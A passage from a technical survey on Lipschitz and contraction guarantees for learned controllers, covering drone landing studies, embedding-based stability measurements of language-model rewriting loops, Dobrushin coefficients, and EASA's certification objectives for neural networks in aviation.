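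In *Neural-Swarm2*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) extended the method to drones of two sizes and flew 16 at once. They replaced one of Neural Lander's assumptions with a measurement of the delay between a motor command and its thrust, and corrected for that delay in the controller. In the 16-drone flight, the largest height error of one small drone fell from 15 to 10 centimetres, even though drones had up to 15 neighbours in flight and at most two in the training data. The network adds up a contribution from each neighbour, so its Lipschitz bound over all neighbours grows as the square root of their number, or by a factor of about 2.7 from two neighbours to 15.

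### An observer that corrects the network

In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) returned to the landing problem and combined a network with an observer, a program that infers the disturbance from the difference between expected and measured motion. The network predicts most of the disturbance, and the observer estimates the rest.

The observer works well only if the remainder changes slowly. With $L_N$ as the network's Lipschitz constant, the proof bounds its rate of change by

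$$L_1+L_N\big(C_z+\lambda_c\|e\|+\|\tilde e\|\big).$$

Here $e$ is the tracking error, $\tilde e$ is the observer's error, $L_1$ bounds how fast the true disturbance changes, $C_z$ covers changes in the planned path and the command, and $\lambda_c$ comes from the controller's gains. The tracking and observer errors therefore affect each other. The proof needs a small-gain condition, which requires the damping of each error to exceed the effect of the other error on it. A smaller $L_N$ makes this condition easier to satisfy.

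The proof assumes the limit $L_1$. The software caps how much the motor command can change between consecutive steps, whereas Neural Lander relied on an argument that the change is limited. But the proof also assumes that the drone follows the control law exactly, which it does not do while the cap is active. Zhang and colleagues do not check the small-gain inequalities for the settings they flew.

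The table gives their mean height errors in centimetres over five landings. PD is a basic controller that reacts to errors in position and velocity. The sloping surface near the landing zone changed the airflow, and the network's training data did not include this surface.

| Controller | Flat ground | Slope nearby |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 | not reported |
| PD and network, as in Neural Lander | 2.49 | 3.74 |
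| PD and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| Neural-ESO, $L_N=0.2$ | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| Neural-ESO, $L_N=0.5$ | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Neural-ESO, $L_N=1$ | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| Neural-ESO, $L_N=2$ | 1.43 | 2.59 |

The network could not fit the force with a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 and was too sensitive with a constant of 2. The best value depended on the conditions. With five landings per setting, small differences mean little. Near the slope, the standard deviation at $L_N=1$ was 2.07, larger than the mean.

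These values of $L_N$ also need converting to physical units before they can be used in the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the network's inputs and outputs by their standard deviations. For example, if the vertical speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second and the disturbance has one of 1 metre per second squared, a slope of 1 in the rescaled network corresponds to a physical slope of 5.

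In fast flight near the ground, the learned model was again a disadvantage, with an error of 4.09 centimetres for Neural-ESO and 1.91 for the observer without a network. Retraining on 30 seconds of the new flights reduced Neural-ESO's error to 0.89 centimetres. The observer made it possible to collect those data safely, a practical benefit that the stability theorem alone does not establish.

### Other flown controllers of 2025 and 2026

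Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, use a recurrent network to adjust the commands themselves. The network is designed to be contracting for every setting of its weights. It receives the planned future states, which are fixed independently of its output, and the difference between the drone's measured state and the state that a model predicted. If the model is exact, this difference comes only from outside disturbances, so the network's output cannot influence its own input. In that case, adding the network to a stabilising controller keeps the whole system contracting. They trained the network in simulation and flew it on a real quadrotor without further tuning.

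The model of a real drone is never exact, so the network's output again feeds back into its input. Suppose the model is $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t$, but the real system responds to commands 20 percent more strongly. If the network multiplies the difference between the real and predicted states by $K$, its next output is $0.2K$ times its last one, so its output grows when $K>5$. A contracting network can have any $K$ above 5, because contraction only makes it forget its own initial state. Pries and Ryll say that model errors therefore require an additional Lipschitz bound on the network. Whether the guarantee holds for the real drone depends on that bound and the size of the model error.

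Contraction metrics have also been used in flight. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a small Crazyflie drone that flew among obstacles with a learned metric and controller. The bounds on the metric were 0.5 and 25, so an initial error could grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, before shrinking. The guarantee also needs data on disturbances, and according to the paper, collecting the data by flying the required number of complete runs is impractical. The metric that Harapanahalli and colleagues verified over a ten-dimensional region has the stronger proof, but they tested it only on a model. The controller brought back some plotted trajectories that had left the verified region, but the certificate does not account for their return.

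Other recent work uses spectral norms but makes weaker claims. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) penalises them when training a model of a quadrotor's unexplained acceleration, to improve predictions outside the training data. The penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee an upper limit. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) normalises the network that chooses a walking robot's actions, but it estimates the spectral norm with a single step of power iteration, which can underestimate it.

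Even an exact bound on such a network's Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that the robot is stable. The system $\dot x=x+u$ with the policy $u=-0.5x$ moves away from zero, although the policy's Lipschitz constant is only 0.5. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how researchers combine normalised networks with Lyapunov or small-gain arguments, which account for the rest of the system.

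### What ten landings can establish

Flights test what the proofs leave out, including sensor noise, delays, weak batteries and programming errors. A crash under conditions that a theorem is meant to cover would show that an assumption or the implementation was wrong. Flights also measure the improvement in landing accuracy, which the stability theorem does not establish because it would also hold for a poor network with a larger $\epsilon_m$.

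The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a successful flight does not confirm that they held. The hypothetical drone above converged although it failed the published test by a factor of ten. A few successful flights also provide little evidence about rare failures. If ten independent landings all succeed, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate under the same conditions is below 26 percent. For five landings, the upper bound is 45 percent.

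Flight logs could support the proof more directly than the landings do. They contain the command and the tracking error at every step, so an engineer can compute the quantities that the proof assumes are bounded, which are a ratio (by $\rho$) and the prediction errors (by $\epsilon_m$). As with sampled slopes, the largest recorded values are only lower bounds on the true maxima.

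## Language-model loops whose contraction is measured in embeddings

A language model can also run in a loop where it receives an instruction and a text, and its output becomes the text for the next step. Programs that revise drafts or let an AI agent continue its own notes work this way. The looped transformers described earlier repeat a block on vectors inside the model, so the repeated step usually has a Jacobian. A step from text to text has no Jacobian because text changes in whole tokens, so researchers turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and measure how the vectors move.

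### Two prompts and fifty steps

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared two such loops. Both used deepseek-r1:8b, sampled at temperature 0.8, and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model was prompted to make the text slightly more natural and fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning. In the other, it was prompted to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny reports one 50-step run for each prompt.

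He compared texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Sentence encoders give even unrelated texts fairly high cosines, so he rescaled the cosines with an increasing function fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs. On this scale, 95 percent of the pairs that people rated very similar score above about 0.65.

A cluster is a stretch of the run in which consecutive texts have a similarity of at least 0.8 and every text lies within a chosen radius of the cluster's centre, where distance is one minus similarity. A cluster can include up to two violations of these conditions in a row. Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, and exploratory if it keeps moving without settling.

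| Measure | Rewriting prompt | Negation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of consecutive texts | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters at radius 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | none |
| Label | contractive | exploratory |

The prompts clearly produce different behaviour, but the label "contractive" depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the last cluster ends at step 47, so the run finishes outside any cluster. At 0.3, one cluster spans the whole run, but 13 of the 51 texts are outliers.

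The label also does not mean mathematical contraction. Tacheny says he assumes no Lipschitz property and only describes finite runs, yet he concludes that the rewriting loop shows "local contractivity in practice". The steps of a contraction shrink steadily, but this loop's steps stay between 0.05 and 0.18. Even if the first step was the longest and the last the shortest, a deterministic loop with constant $K$ would need $0.18K^{49}\ge0.05$, so $K$ would be at least 0.974. The Banach error bound would then allow the final text to be about 1.9 from the fixed point, on a scale where unrelated texts are about 1 apart.

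The published texts are still changing at step 50. The sentence has grown from 11 words to 27, and "generations" has become "time zones", although the prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning exactly.

### A contraction factor from successive steps

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a contraction factor directly. Its loop protects an image classifier built on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. Each round uses the vectors for the class names to adjust how CLIP processes the image, then uses the resulting image vector to adjust the class-name vectors, without rewriting any text.

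If $z_k$ is the image vector after $k$ rounds and $T$ is one round of the loop, the measured factor is

$$\hat q=\frac{\|T(z_{k+1})-T(z_k)\|}{\|z_{k+1}-z_k\|}=\frac{\|z_{k+2}-z_{k+1}\|}{\|z_{k+1}-z_k\|},$$

the length of one step divided by the length of the step before. On photographs of textures, the median was about 0.0001 for both ordinary and attacked images, and the factor was below 1 in every run. Liu and colleagues call this local evidence and "not a global Lipschitz certificate".

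The convergence theorem requires a constant below 1 on the smallest closed set that contains the states of one run. For a given image, the loop always starts from the same class-name vectors, so convergence of that run may be all a user needs. But another theorem bounds how far a perturbed image can move the fixed point. It compares the runs for two images and assumes that both loops contract on the same set, which measurements within single runs don't test.

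Some of the reported numbers also conflict. With a factor of 0.0001, the distance to the fixed point should fall ten-thousandfold in one round, but it falls from $1.9\times10^{-6}$ to $8.9\times10^{-7}$ and then to $8.5\times10^{-7}$. Rounding errors may explain this, since the distances are close to the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The paper also gives average constants of 1.39 and 1.03 for the two halves of a round on ordinary images, but an average of 0.000146 for their product. An average of products can differ from the product of the averages, but the paper doesn't explain why the gap is so large.

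### Halving steps with two destinations

Even perfectly measured steps cannot establish contraction. Consider the function

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x/2 & \text{if } x\le1,\\ 10+(x-10)/2 & \text{if } x>1.\end{cases}$$

Each step of every run is exactly half as long as the one before, so $\hat q=\tfrac12$. But a run from 0.99 converges to 0, while a run from 1.01 converges to 10. After one step the two runs are 5.01 apart, about 250 times their initial distance. This ratio grows without bound as the two starting points approach 1 from opposite sides, so $f$ has no finite Lipschitz constant.

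A run that starts on one side of 1 stays on that side, so its steps never cross the jump. Recording more runs does not help if we only compare each run with itself. A loop that revises a reference letter could behave similarly, making a slightly favourable draft glowing and a slightly unfavourable one damning, while its changes to each letter keep getting smaller.

### What paired runs add

A better test starts two runs from nearly identical texts and records the distance between them at every step. If the distance grows, the loop is not a contraction in that metric. The pair 0.99 and 1.01 separates immediately, but the pair 0.2 and 0.4 only moves closer together. Testers therefore need to try many different starts and search for pairs that separate. As with the gradients sampled for CLEVER, finding any number of pairs that move closer together does not prove that the rest do.

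Because sampling is random, two runs from the same text can separate. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran gpt-4o-mini for 30 steps, adding each output to a growing transcript, and sorted the final texts into clusters. Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time. When he inserted extra text into one run of each pair, that rate levelled off at about 67 percent, so the insertion accounts for only about 32 percentage points.

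The result also depends on how much of the transcript the program keeps, so a stability measurement made with one setting may not hold for another. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved about 36 percent of runs out of their original cluster and left them outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, the share was about half after inserting 400 tokens and between 75 and 80 percent after inserting 1,500.

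Testers can remove some of the randomness by giving both runs the same random numbers. A simple example is

$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac12x_t\pm1,$$

where a coin toss decides the sign. The number never settles, but two runs with the same tosses halve their distance at every step. Large steps therefore don't rule out contraction in a random loop. Tacheny's negation loop might forget its starting sentence as quickly as his rewriting loop does, and one run of each cannot show whether it does.

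### Discrete text, embeddings and tools

Always choosing the most probable token removes the sampling, but the loop may still not converge. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue." It wrote "We start with a prologue.", then returned to the first sentence, and kept alternating between the two. Each step swaps the two sentences and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the loop is not a contraction in any metric.

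Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when several models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. Changing the prompt or the model between rounds did not stop this in further tests on paragraphs. Tacheny's method could label such a cycle contractive, because two sentences with nearly the same meaning fit in one cluster.

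If distance is the number of single-character edits between two texts, no useful deterministic loop can be a contraction. A contraction would have to map two texts one edit apart to outputs less than one edit apart, which means identical outputs. Since a series of single edits can turn any text into any other, every text would then produce the same output.

Embedding distances can be smaller than one edit, but embeddings leave out information. Two long contracts that differ in one digit of an account number may have almost the same embedding. If the next step looks up the account, the outputs may have little in common. The current embedding then does not determine the next one, even without random sampling, so the loop defines no map on embeddings to which the Banach theorem could apply. Tacheny does not claim that the embedding is the loop's true state.

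Calibrating the similarity causes a further problem because it can change the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the actual distances. Tacheny notes that his clusters and labels depend only on the order of the similarities, so an order-preserving conversion would not change his qualitative conclusions. It could still change a Lipschitz constant. For example, the map $x \mapsto x/2$ has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$ on the number line. If we replace each distance $d$ with $d/(1+d)$, the order of the distances stays the same, but the constant becomes 1, because the map hardly reduces the new distance between points that are very far apart.

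Tools and other people's data add inputs that the model does not control. If two runs receive the same outside data and every step contracts by the same factor in the same metric, the runs approach each other, although new data may keep both of them moving. But if the program bases its searches on the text, the search engine becomes part of the loop. If the rewriting step alone has constant 0.5 and the search results add at most 0.8 for each unit of change in the text, the bound for the whole loop is 1.3. A one-word change to a query can bring up a different page, so the constant may be much larger.

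### The Dobrushin coefficient

For a random loop we can compare the probabilities of all possible next texts instead of comparing individual texts. Let $P(x,z)$ be the probability that state $x$ leads to state $z$, where a state includes everything that the program carries to the next step. The Dobrushin coefficient is the largest total-variation distance between two next-state distributions:

$$\delta(P)=\max_{x,y}\;\frac12\sum_z|P(x,z)-P(y,z)|.$$

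The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. R. Dobrushin proposed the coefficient in 1956, according to *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023).

As *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) explains, the coefficient is the Lipschitz constant of the step, treated as a map from distributions to distributions. It never exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the Banach theorem guarantees that the loop has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it wherever it starts.

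In the example of the alternating sentences, when the model always switches between "begin" and "start", the two next-state distributions have nothing in common and the coefficient is 1. If it instead switches with probability 0.9 and otherwise repeats the sentence, the coefficient is 0.8. The text still alternates most of the time, but after 20 steps the choice of starting sentence changes the probability of any outcome by only about 1 percentage point ($0.8^{20}\approx0.012$).

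The coefficients of successive steps also multiply when the rules change between steps, a property that *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) uses. So a loop with changing prompts can still have a guarantee if enough of its steps have a coefficient clearly below 1.

### An illustrative bound for 100 tokens

The coefficient $\delta(P)$ is below 1 if all next-state distributions share some probability mass. *Exponential forgetting of smoothing distributions for pairwise Markov models* (2021) gives the standard condition. If there are a distribution $\xi$ and a number $\varepsilon>0$ such that $P(x,z)\ge\varepsilon\,\xi(z)$ for all $x$ and $z$, then $\delta(P)\le1-\varepsilon$.

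The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and do not come from a particular model. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least $10^{-10}$ at every position whatever came before, and each output has exactly 100 tokens and becomes the entire next state. Every possible output then has a probability of at least $10^{-1000}$, and there are $50{,}000^{100}$ outputs. Taking $\xi$ to be uniform over them gives

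$$\varepsilon=\left(50{,}000\times10^{-10}\right)^{100}=\left(5\times10^{-6}\right)^{100}\approx10^{-530}.$$

The provable coefficient is at most $1-10^{-530}$. This is technically a contraction, but the bound guarantees only that the influence of the start halves within about $10^{530}$ steps. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can reduce the smallest token probability to about $10^{-20}$, which reduces $\varepsilon$ to about $10^{-1530}$.

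Truncated sampling removes even this guarantee. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, so two states may have no possible output in common, which makes the coefficient exactly 1.

The bound is crude, but the true coefficient of a good rewriting loop must also be close to 1, because preserving meaning makes each output depend strongly on its input. Suppose the loop turns a text about music into another about music 99.9 percent of the time, and a text about taxes into one about music 0.1 percent of the time. The probability that the output is about music then differs by 0.998 between the two inputs, so the coefficient is at least 0.998.

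The loop may contract more over many steps, because the coefficient for several steps together can be below 1 even when the one-step coefficient is 1. According to *Doeblin Curves* (2026), the one-step coefficient often equals 1, and finer measures called Dobrushin curves can still detect contraction in that case.

Some loops do not settle during experiments. Geng and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini for 500 rephrasing steps with truncated sampling. Depending on the source of the starting sentences, 66 to 76 percent of the runs still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), a toy model that generates one token per step reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at a high temperature but did not reach it at a temperature of 0.2.

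A version of the coefficient based on the Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the possible outputs are. For the coin-toss loop $\tfrac12x\pm1$, the ordinary coefficient is 1 because runs from 0 and from 1 have no possible next value in common. The Wasserstein version is $\tfrac12$ because the starts are one unit apart and each possible next value from one lies half a unit from a possible next value from the other. For text, paired runs with shared random numbers can estimate an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the outputs of the two starts tested. A contraction bound would have to cover every pair of states, using a distance that does not treat states with different next steps as identical.

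## What aviation certification asks of a learned component

The researchers in the cases so far chose what to prove or measure, but manufacturers of aircraft equipment have to satisfy an authority before a safety-related component can fly. For conventional software, engineers trace each part of the program to a written requirement and test it. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains that this approach fails for neural networks because no weight or line of code represents a design decision that engineers could trace to a requirement. Tests can also easily run all of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour.

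The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to close this gap with "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data, the training and the trained model.

### Guidance, proposals and standards

EASA sets out learning assurance in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, now at Issue 02. It covers systems that assist a person and systems that act under a person's full oversight. Applicants can use the paper to prepare for approval, though EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance. Initially, EASA will not accept networks trained on labelled data at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure would be most serious, but will accept them at lower levels. It will not accept systems that keep learning in service.

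Formal rulemaking began later, with EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 according to the Czech CAA's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade outlet Avionics and Testing Innovations, in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

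Two other documents deal with formal methods, which prove properties mathematically instead of testing examples. EASA and Collins published the research report ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) in April 2023. ISO/IEC (2023) published the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, Part 2 (ISO/IEC 24029-2), that August. The standard covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness, and it is not specific to aviation.

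### Trained model and inference model

EASA calls a model stable if small disturbances to its input, such as sensor noise, do not change its output too much. Machine-learning researchers usually call this robustness. EASA uses "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in a camera image, inputs from outside the approved conditions, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

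EASA also distinguishes the trained model, which exists in the training software, from the inference model, the executable version for the aircraft's hardware. To produce the inference model, engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training and convert the file format. They may also change the number format or use a faster algorithm for convolutions. Engineers therefore have to do most of the checks on both models.

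| Evidence | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test data | LM-09 | IMP-08 |
| Stability throughout the approved conditions | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Properties preserved after conversion | not applicable | IMP-06 |
| Effect of different software and hardware | not applicable | IMP-07 |

The codes are EASA's numbers for its objectives. Another objective, LM-11, is to analyze how much the result of training varies if some training data change or training starts from different random weights.

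The applicant has to state in advance how far the outputs of the two models may differ. Let $f$ be the trained model, $\hat f$ the inference model and $\tau$ this tolerance. If $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L$ and the two models never differ by more than $\tau$, then

$$|\hat f(x)-\hat f(y)|\le L\|x-y\|+2\tau.$$

Suppose a network predicts how many hours a part will last, and its requirements allow a given disturbance to change the prediction by at most 20 hours. If the Lipschitz bound limits the change to 15 hours and $\tau$ is 2 hours, the inference model's prediction changes by at most $15 + 2\tau = 19$ hours, which meets the requirement. With $\tau = 3$ hours, the bound rises to 21 hours and the proof fails.

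This argument works only if $\tau$ holds for every permitted input, but running both models on the test data establishes it only for those data. EASA expects applicants to need special methods, such as formal methods, to show that conversion has preserved the model's properties. Murray's float32 counterexamples illustrate why a proof about the trained model alone is not enough.

EASA does not require a separate analysis of platform differences if an applicant verifies all the properties on the target hardware. But it considers its existing hardware guidance incomplete for graphics processors, partly because the order in which these processors execute operations can vary.

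### Where a Lipschitz bound would fit

Neither EASA's stability and robustness objectives nor the means of compliance it anticipates for them mention Lipschitz bounds. For stability, EASA anticipates test cases that apply expected disturbances to normal inputs and edge cases. For the robustness of the trained model, it calls formal methods promising but, in the current state of research, "limited to local evaluations". ISO/IEC's public abstract covers formal methods in general, not Lipschitz bounds specifically, and EASA's short description of its 2025 proposal mentions no verification method.

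An applicant could still offer a Lipschitz certificate, because applicants choose their stability metrics and propose their means of compliance in a plan. EASA would have to agree that the certificate is sufficient. It also wants the size of the tested disturbances to represent real operating conditions. A certified radius of 36/255, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, would be useful only if the applicant could show that it covers the disturbances expected in service.

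Cofer's list of possible tools includes the closest approach to a Lipschitz argument, which is to analyse a network's gradients to find an upper bound on its outputs between the training points. The slope between those points would need a proved bound, as in the grid proofs for contraction metrics.

EASA does name a different mathematical bound, on how much worse a model may perform in operation than on its training data. In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is less than

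$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the family of models. With $d=10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta$ at one in a million, the error rate in operation could still be 23 percentage points higher. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent test examples would reduce the figure to about 0.26 points at the same confidence.

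Both figures describe average error on inputs from the same source. Like the 13,800 clean tests discussed in connection with CLEVER, they do not bound the error on the worst input.

### ForMuLA's bearing-life estimator

ForMuLA's example is a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will keep working. Its output supports maintenance on the ground. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe how they turned the network's requirements into properties that a verifier can check.

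Collins also contributed the problem to VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three convolutional ReLU networks that differ in number of filters and input size. For robustness, the verifiers had to consider changes of 5 to 40 percent to 2 to 16 inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the same networks and ranges.

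Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a mathematical form of local stability for networks that stand in for another model. For a network with a single output, such as this estimator, it becomes

$$\max_{z\in\Omega(x)}\;\max\big(f(z)-u(x),\;l(x)-f(z)\big)\le0.$$

Here $x$ is a recorded input, $\Omega(x)$ is the set of its permitted disturbances, and $l(x)$ and $u(x)$ are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. Suppose the network predicts 200 hours for $x$ and any output from 180 to 220 is acceptable. If its outputs on $\Omega(x)$ run from 191 to 214, the left side is $-6$ and the property holds. If one disturbed input gives 223, the left side is at least 3 and the property fails.

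A local Lipschitz bound $L$ on $\Omega(x)$ would also prove this property if $L$ times the length of the largest disturbance were at most 20 hours. The property does not imply such a bound, because it limits the output's range but not its slope. Relative disturbances can understate the noise in readings near zero. In Ducoffe's example, each input can change by up to 5 percent of its size, so an input of exactly zero cannot change.

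Kirov and colleagues wrote the properties as linear constraints and checked them with an existing network verifier. They also developed a two-step method. One step, abstract interpretation, follows a whole set of inputs through the network and computes a range that contains every possible output. In the example, a range of 185 to 214 would prove the property, but a range of 185 to 226 would leave it undecided because the network might never produce 226. The other step runs simulations in search of a violation. An output of 223 would refute the property, but finding no violation would leave it undecided.

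EASA reports that the project gave concrete evidence of how formal methods and supporting statistics can help verify data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also says the tools need further development before they scale to larger networks. Its summary does not give the numbers of properties the tools proved, refuted or failed to decide in the time allowed.

Even a complete set of local proofs would not show that the requirements hold for every permitted input, because Kirov and colleagues checked only regions around the points of the test dataset. They left it to future work to test whether these regions can stand in for the whole input domain and to bound the error this introduces. Covering the domain with local boxes would take at least $10^{16}$ boxes if each covered a tenth of the range of each of 16 inputs. EASA's stability objective requires coverage of the whole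 domain, so proofs around test points support it but do not fully meet it.

Some requirements concern the direction of a change as well as its size. A monotonicity property, for example, could require that the predicted life never rises when a sign of wear increases. A Lipschitz bound cannot prove this, since a small slope can have the wrong sign. Cofer describes another network, which Boeing built to avoid collisions. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the network turned its aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but the analysis also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A Lipschitz bound cannot rule out this kind of error either, because a very stable network can make the same wrong choice for every nearby input.

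### The operational design domain

A Lipschitz bound holds for a stated set of inputs, and EASA's framework has a procedure for defining such a set. The operational design domain lists the conditions for which engineers design the learned component, including the range of each relevant parameter. This list determines which data they collect and which conditions the stability checks must cover. Specialists check whether the list is correct and complete.

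The permitted range of one parameter may depend on another. For example, a component might be approved for temperatures from $-40$ to 40 degrees near the ground, but only from $-40$ to 0 at high altitude. The resulting domain is L-shaped and therefore not convex, so the component's largest slope inside it can be smaller than its Lipschitz constant there. A verifier can instead bound the slope over the smallest box that contains the domain. This bound is valid but conservative, because the box also includes temperatures above 0 at high altitude, which the approval excludes.

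Images are harder to handle because the parameters of the domain are not the network's inputs. The domain may include light fog, but the network receives pixels, and a small ball around a clear image does not contain the same scene in fog. A proof for that ball covers only slight pixel noise. EASA recognises that some parameters of image systems will need to be defined by meaning.

Based on this difference, Cofer suggests that networks with a few sensor inputs of known range could qualify even for level A, the most critical, if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. EASA's initial limit excludes levels A and B however simple the network is.

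### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

A certificate for the operational design domain covers only inputs from within that domain. EASA therefore asks applicants to specify how the system will monitor the domain, detect unfamiliar inputs and record data during operation.

When the input is a few sensor readings, the monitor can check that each is within its permitted range. Apart from sensor errors, this check is exact if the certificate covers every combination of values within those ranges. If the certificate relies on tests, the readings can all be in range and still form a combination that was never tested. When the input is an image, the monitor has to estimate how unusual it is compared with the training data. The monitor can miss some unfamiliar images, and the system then continues as if the certificate applied.

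The system also needs a safe fallback when a monitor raises an alarm. In a collision-avoidance demonstration by Collins, a network and a backup planner each proposed a route. A separate program predicted where each route would take the aircraft, compared this with the predicted path of the other aircraft, and chose a plan. Collins also tested the system with a deliberately defective network. Because the program checks the proposed route, it can reject a bad plan even if the input looked normal. This protection depends on accurate predictions and a safe backup route.

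Slow changes in the environment are harder to notice in flight, since each input can stay within its range. EASA wants developers to look for them in recorded data.

### After retraining or a change of hardware

EASA's objectives indicate how much of the evidence a developer would have to renew after a change. The table compares this with how the same change affects a Lipschitz bound.

| Change | Lipschitz bound of the network | Evidence to renew |
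|---|---|---|
| Retraining | recompute it, unless the design guarantees it for all weights | verification of both models |
| Pruning or coarser weights | recompute it, since the change can break a built-in guarantee | verification of both models |
| New chip or software library | unchanged in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors may differ | verification of the inference model |
| Wider operational design domain | a local bound does not cover the new inputs | data and verification for the new conditions |

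When a developer adapts an existing model to a new task by further training, EASA applies both its training objectives and its implementation objectives to the resulting model. Even with a 1-Lipschitz design, the developer would have to verify accuracy and robustness again, because retraining changes the network's scores and therefore its certified radii.

If engineers retrain or otherwise adjust a model because it performed poorly on the test set, they begin fitting it to that set, and a good result there no longer shows how the model will perform on new data. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set. It also asks applicants to control versions of the model, its datasets and the tools that transformed the data, so that an inspector can tell which model each piece of evidence belongs to.
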